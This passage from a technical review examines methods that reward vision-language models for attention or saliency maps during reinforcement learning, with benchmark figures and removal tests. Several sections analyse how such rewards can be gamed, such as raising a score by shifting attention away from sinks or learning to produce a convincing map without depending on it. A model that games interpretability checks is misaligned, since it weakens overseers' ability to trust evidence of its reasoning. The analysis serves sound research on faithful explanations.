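where the sum covers all heads and layers. Here α_p is the attention weight on the token, h_p is its vector, W_v and W_o are the head's value and output matrices, and u is the word's vector in the output layer. To trace the route through the reasoning, the method replaces α_p with

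α̃_p = Σ_t (answer's attention to t) × (t's attention to p)

where t runs over the reasoning tokens. Like attention rollout, this multiplies the weights along each route, but it ignores any attention that goes straight from the answer to the lamp.

The product is only approximate. It multiplies weights from the same layer, although information that moves from the lamp to "red" in one layer can reach the answer only in a later layer. It also counts only direct contributions. Gong and colleagues justify this by citing earlier findings that indirect contributions are minor, but the officer's cap example from Yuan and colleagues suggests that they can matter a great deal.

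The training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. An answer's score is the sum of one point for being correct, one point for the right format, and the share of the map that falls inside a box around the relevant part of the picture. The training set has 8,080 questions with such boxes.

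The map score is the share of the map's total that falls inside the box, so it doesn't measure how much image information passes through the reasoning tokens. If the map has a total of 0.10 and 0.06 of it is inside the box, the score is 0.6. If ten times less information passes through the reasoning, the score is 0.006 / 0.010, which is also 0.6. This contradicts Gong and colleagues' argument that a model which skips its own reasoning will get a low score because little image information passes through those tokens. The reward favours reasoning that draws on the right place, but it doesn't penalise a model for hardly using its reasoning.

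For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the published scores on nine benchmarks average 65.1% before training and 68.6% after it. The map reward accounts for 1.5 points of this gain, less than half, and the rest of the training accounts for the remainder. The share of the map inside human boxes, a measure of plausibility, rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, but it also rose to 25.3% in a version trained without the map reward.

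The paper also includes deletion tests that compare seven ways of making a map, but no random map as a baseline. Hiding the top 5% of pixels in photographs lowered the model's normalised score for its own description to 71.0% with the new map and 76.4% with the next best. The larger drop supports the choice of map, but the tests used the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so they don't show whether the map stayed faithful once training had rewarded it.

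### Attending to what the text mentions

Human boxes assume that there is one right place to look. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, take the target from the model's own reasoning. During training, they split the reasoning into sentences and keep the ones that describe the image. An object detector draws boxes around whatever each sentence mentions, and the saliency score for the sentence is

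φ = average attention inside the boxes / highest attention on any patch

The attention comes from two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B. Berger and colleagues chose these heads because their scores correlated best with correct answers.

Across 25 benchmarks, the average score was 64.3% with the saliency reward and 63.5% without it. The model trained with the reward had the best score on nine benchmarks but did worse than the original Qwen3-VL-8B on others, including HallusionBench, where the score fell from 63.2% to 55.7%. Rewarding attention to the centre of the picture gave an average of 63.4%, and rewarding attention to objects named in the question gave 63.3%, so the boxes from the reasoning seem to matter. But the margins are small, and the published error bars cover the choice of questions, not differences between training runs.

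The team also retrained Saliency-R1 on the newer model, where it averaged 63.6%, almost the same as training without a map reward. The two runs differed in a few settings, but the 1.5-point gain on the older model may not carry over to the newer one.

A model's saliency score could rise because the model attends more to what its text mentions, or because it writes more about what it already attends to. To separate these explanations, Berger and colleagues fed the same 200 pieces of reasoning to the model before and after the GRPO stage. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention inside the boxes was 46.2% both times. Averaged over all heads in layer 22, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, a small but statistically significant increase. The text changed much more. The average response shrank from 230 tokens to 150, and its sentences referred to larger regions.

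So the model mostly learned to write about places it already attended to. This might make its text a better report of its attention, or just vaguer. For example, "There is a traffic light" is easier to match with a heat map than "the top lamp is red", but it gives less of the reason the driver should stop.

The score can also rise without any extra attention to the region. If the boxes have an average attention of 0.03 and a sink in the corner has 0.10, φ is 0.3. Halving the sink's attention raises φ to 0.6. This may have happened here, since the two heads moved attention mainly from the corners to other parts of the border.

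### A map as a training target

A good map is weaker evidence of a model's real reasoning if training rewarded the map, because the model may have learned to produce it without relying on the marked region. For example, the model could put more attention on tokens whose value vectors add little. Gong and colleagues trained one model with the map reward alone, and its accuracy was only 0.6 points below the full version's. That suggests the reward taught the model something useful, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the places the map marks.

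A removal test on the trained model addresses this directly, provided that training didn't reward the model for passing it. An, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *NAS-PO*, ran one. Their method trains attention without boxes. It splits the attention on each image token j into two parts:

a_j = m × ρ_j

where m is the total attention on the image and ρ_j is token j's share of it, like the rescaled score on a heat map. Answers that use the image more get a larger training update, upwards if they are right and downwards if they are wrong. For answers that score above the group's average, the method also keeps m and ρ close to the values recorded when the model wrote them. It never decides which region is relevant, so it can also reinforce irrelevant attention that happened to accompany a right answer.

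To test the result, the team took questions that the model had answered correctly and painted over the 15% of image patches with the most attention, after correcting for attention sinks. They then did the same with the 15% with the least attention. The score is the percentage of answers that became wrong in the first case minus the percentage in the second. It was 31.4 points for the trained model and 13.5 for a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and the trained model scored higher on every benchmark.

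| Study | Accuracy gain from the attention term | Change in agreement with boxes | Removal score on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 1.5 points | 25.3% to 30.1% | Not in the main results |
| Berger and colleagues | 0.8 points | 61.2% to 62.1% | None |
| An and colleagues, 8B model | 4.5 points | No boxes | 13.5 to 31.4 points |

The agreement figures are based on different boxes and different maps, so they can't be compared with each other. The accuracy gains also come from different benchmarks.

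The removal test is the best of the three answers to the worry about training targets, but its control is weak. The patches with the least attention may be blank paper around a diagram, which would rarely matter if hidden. The trained model may also have become more sensitive to damage anywhere in the picture. Suppose hiding the top patches spoils 35% of the answers and hiding the bottom ones spoils 4%, for a score of 31. If hiding random patches spoiled 30%, the map's top patches would matter only slightly more than random ones. Zhu and colleagues included random masks when they tested their trained grounder, and its map still did clearly better than those masks.

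Neither test can check the third or fourth claim, because painting over a patch removes every property it shows. A geometry problem from An and colleagues illustrates the gap. Their trained model correctly worked out that a circle's radius was 5 cm, then gave 2.5 cm as its answer without a valid reason for the change.
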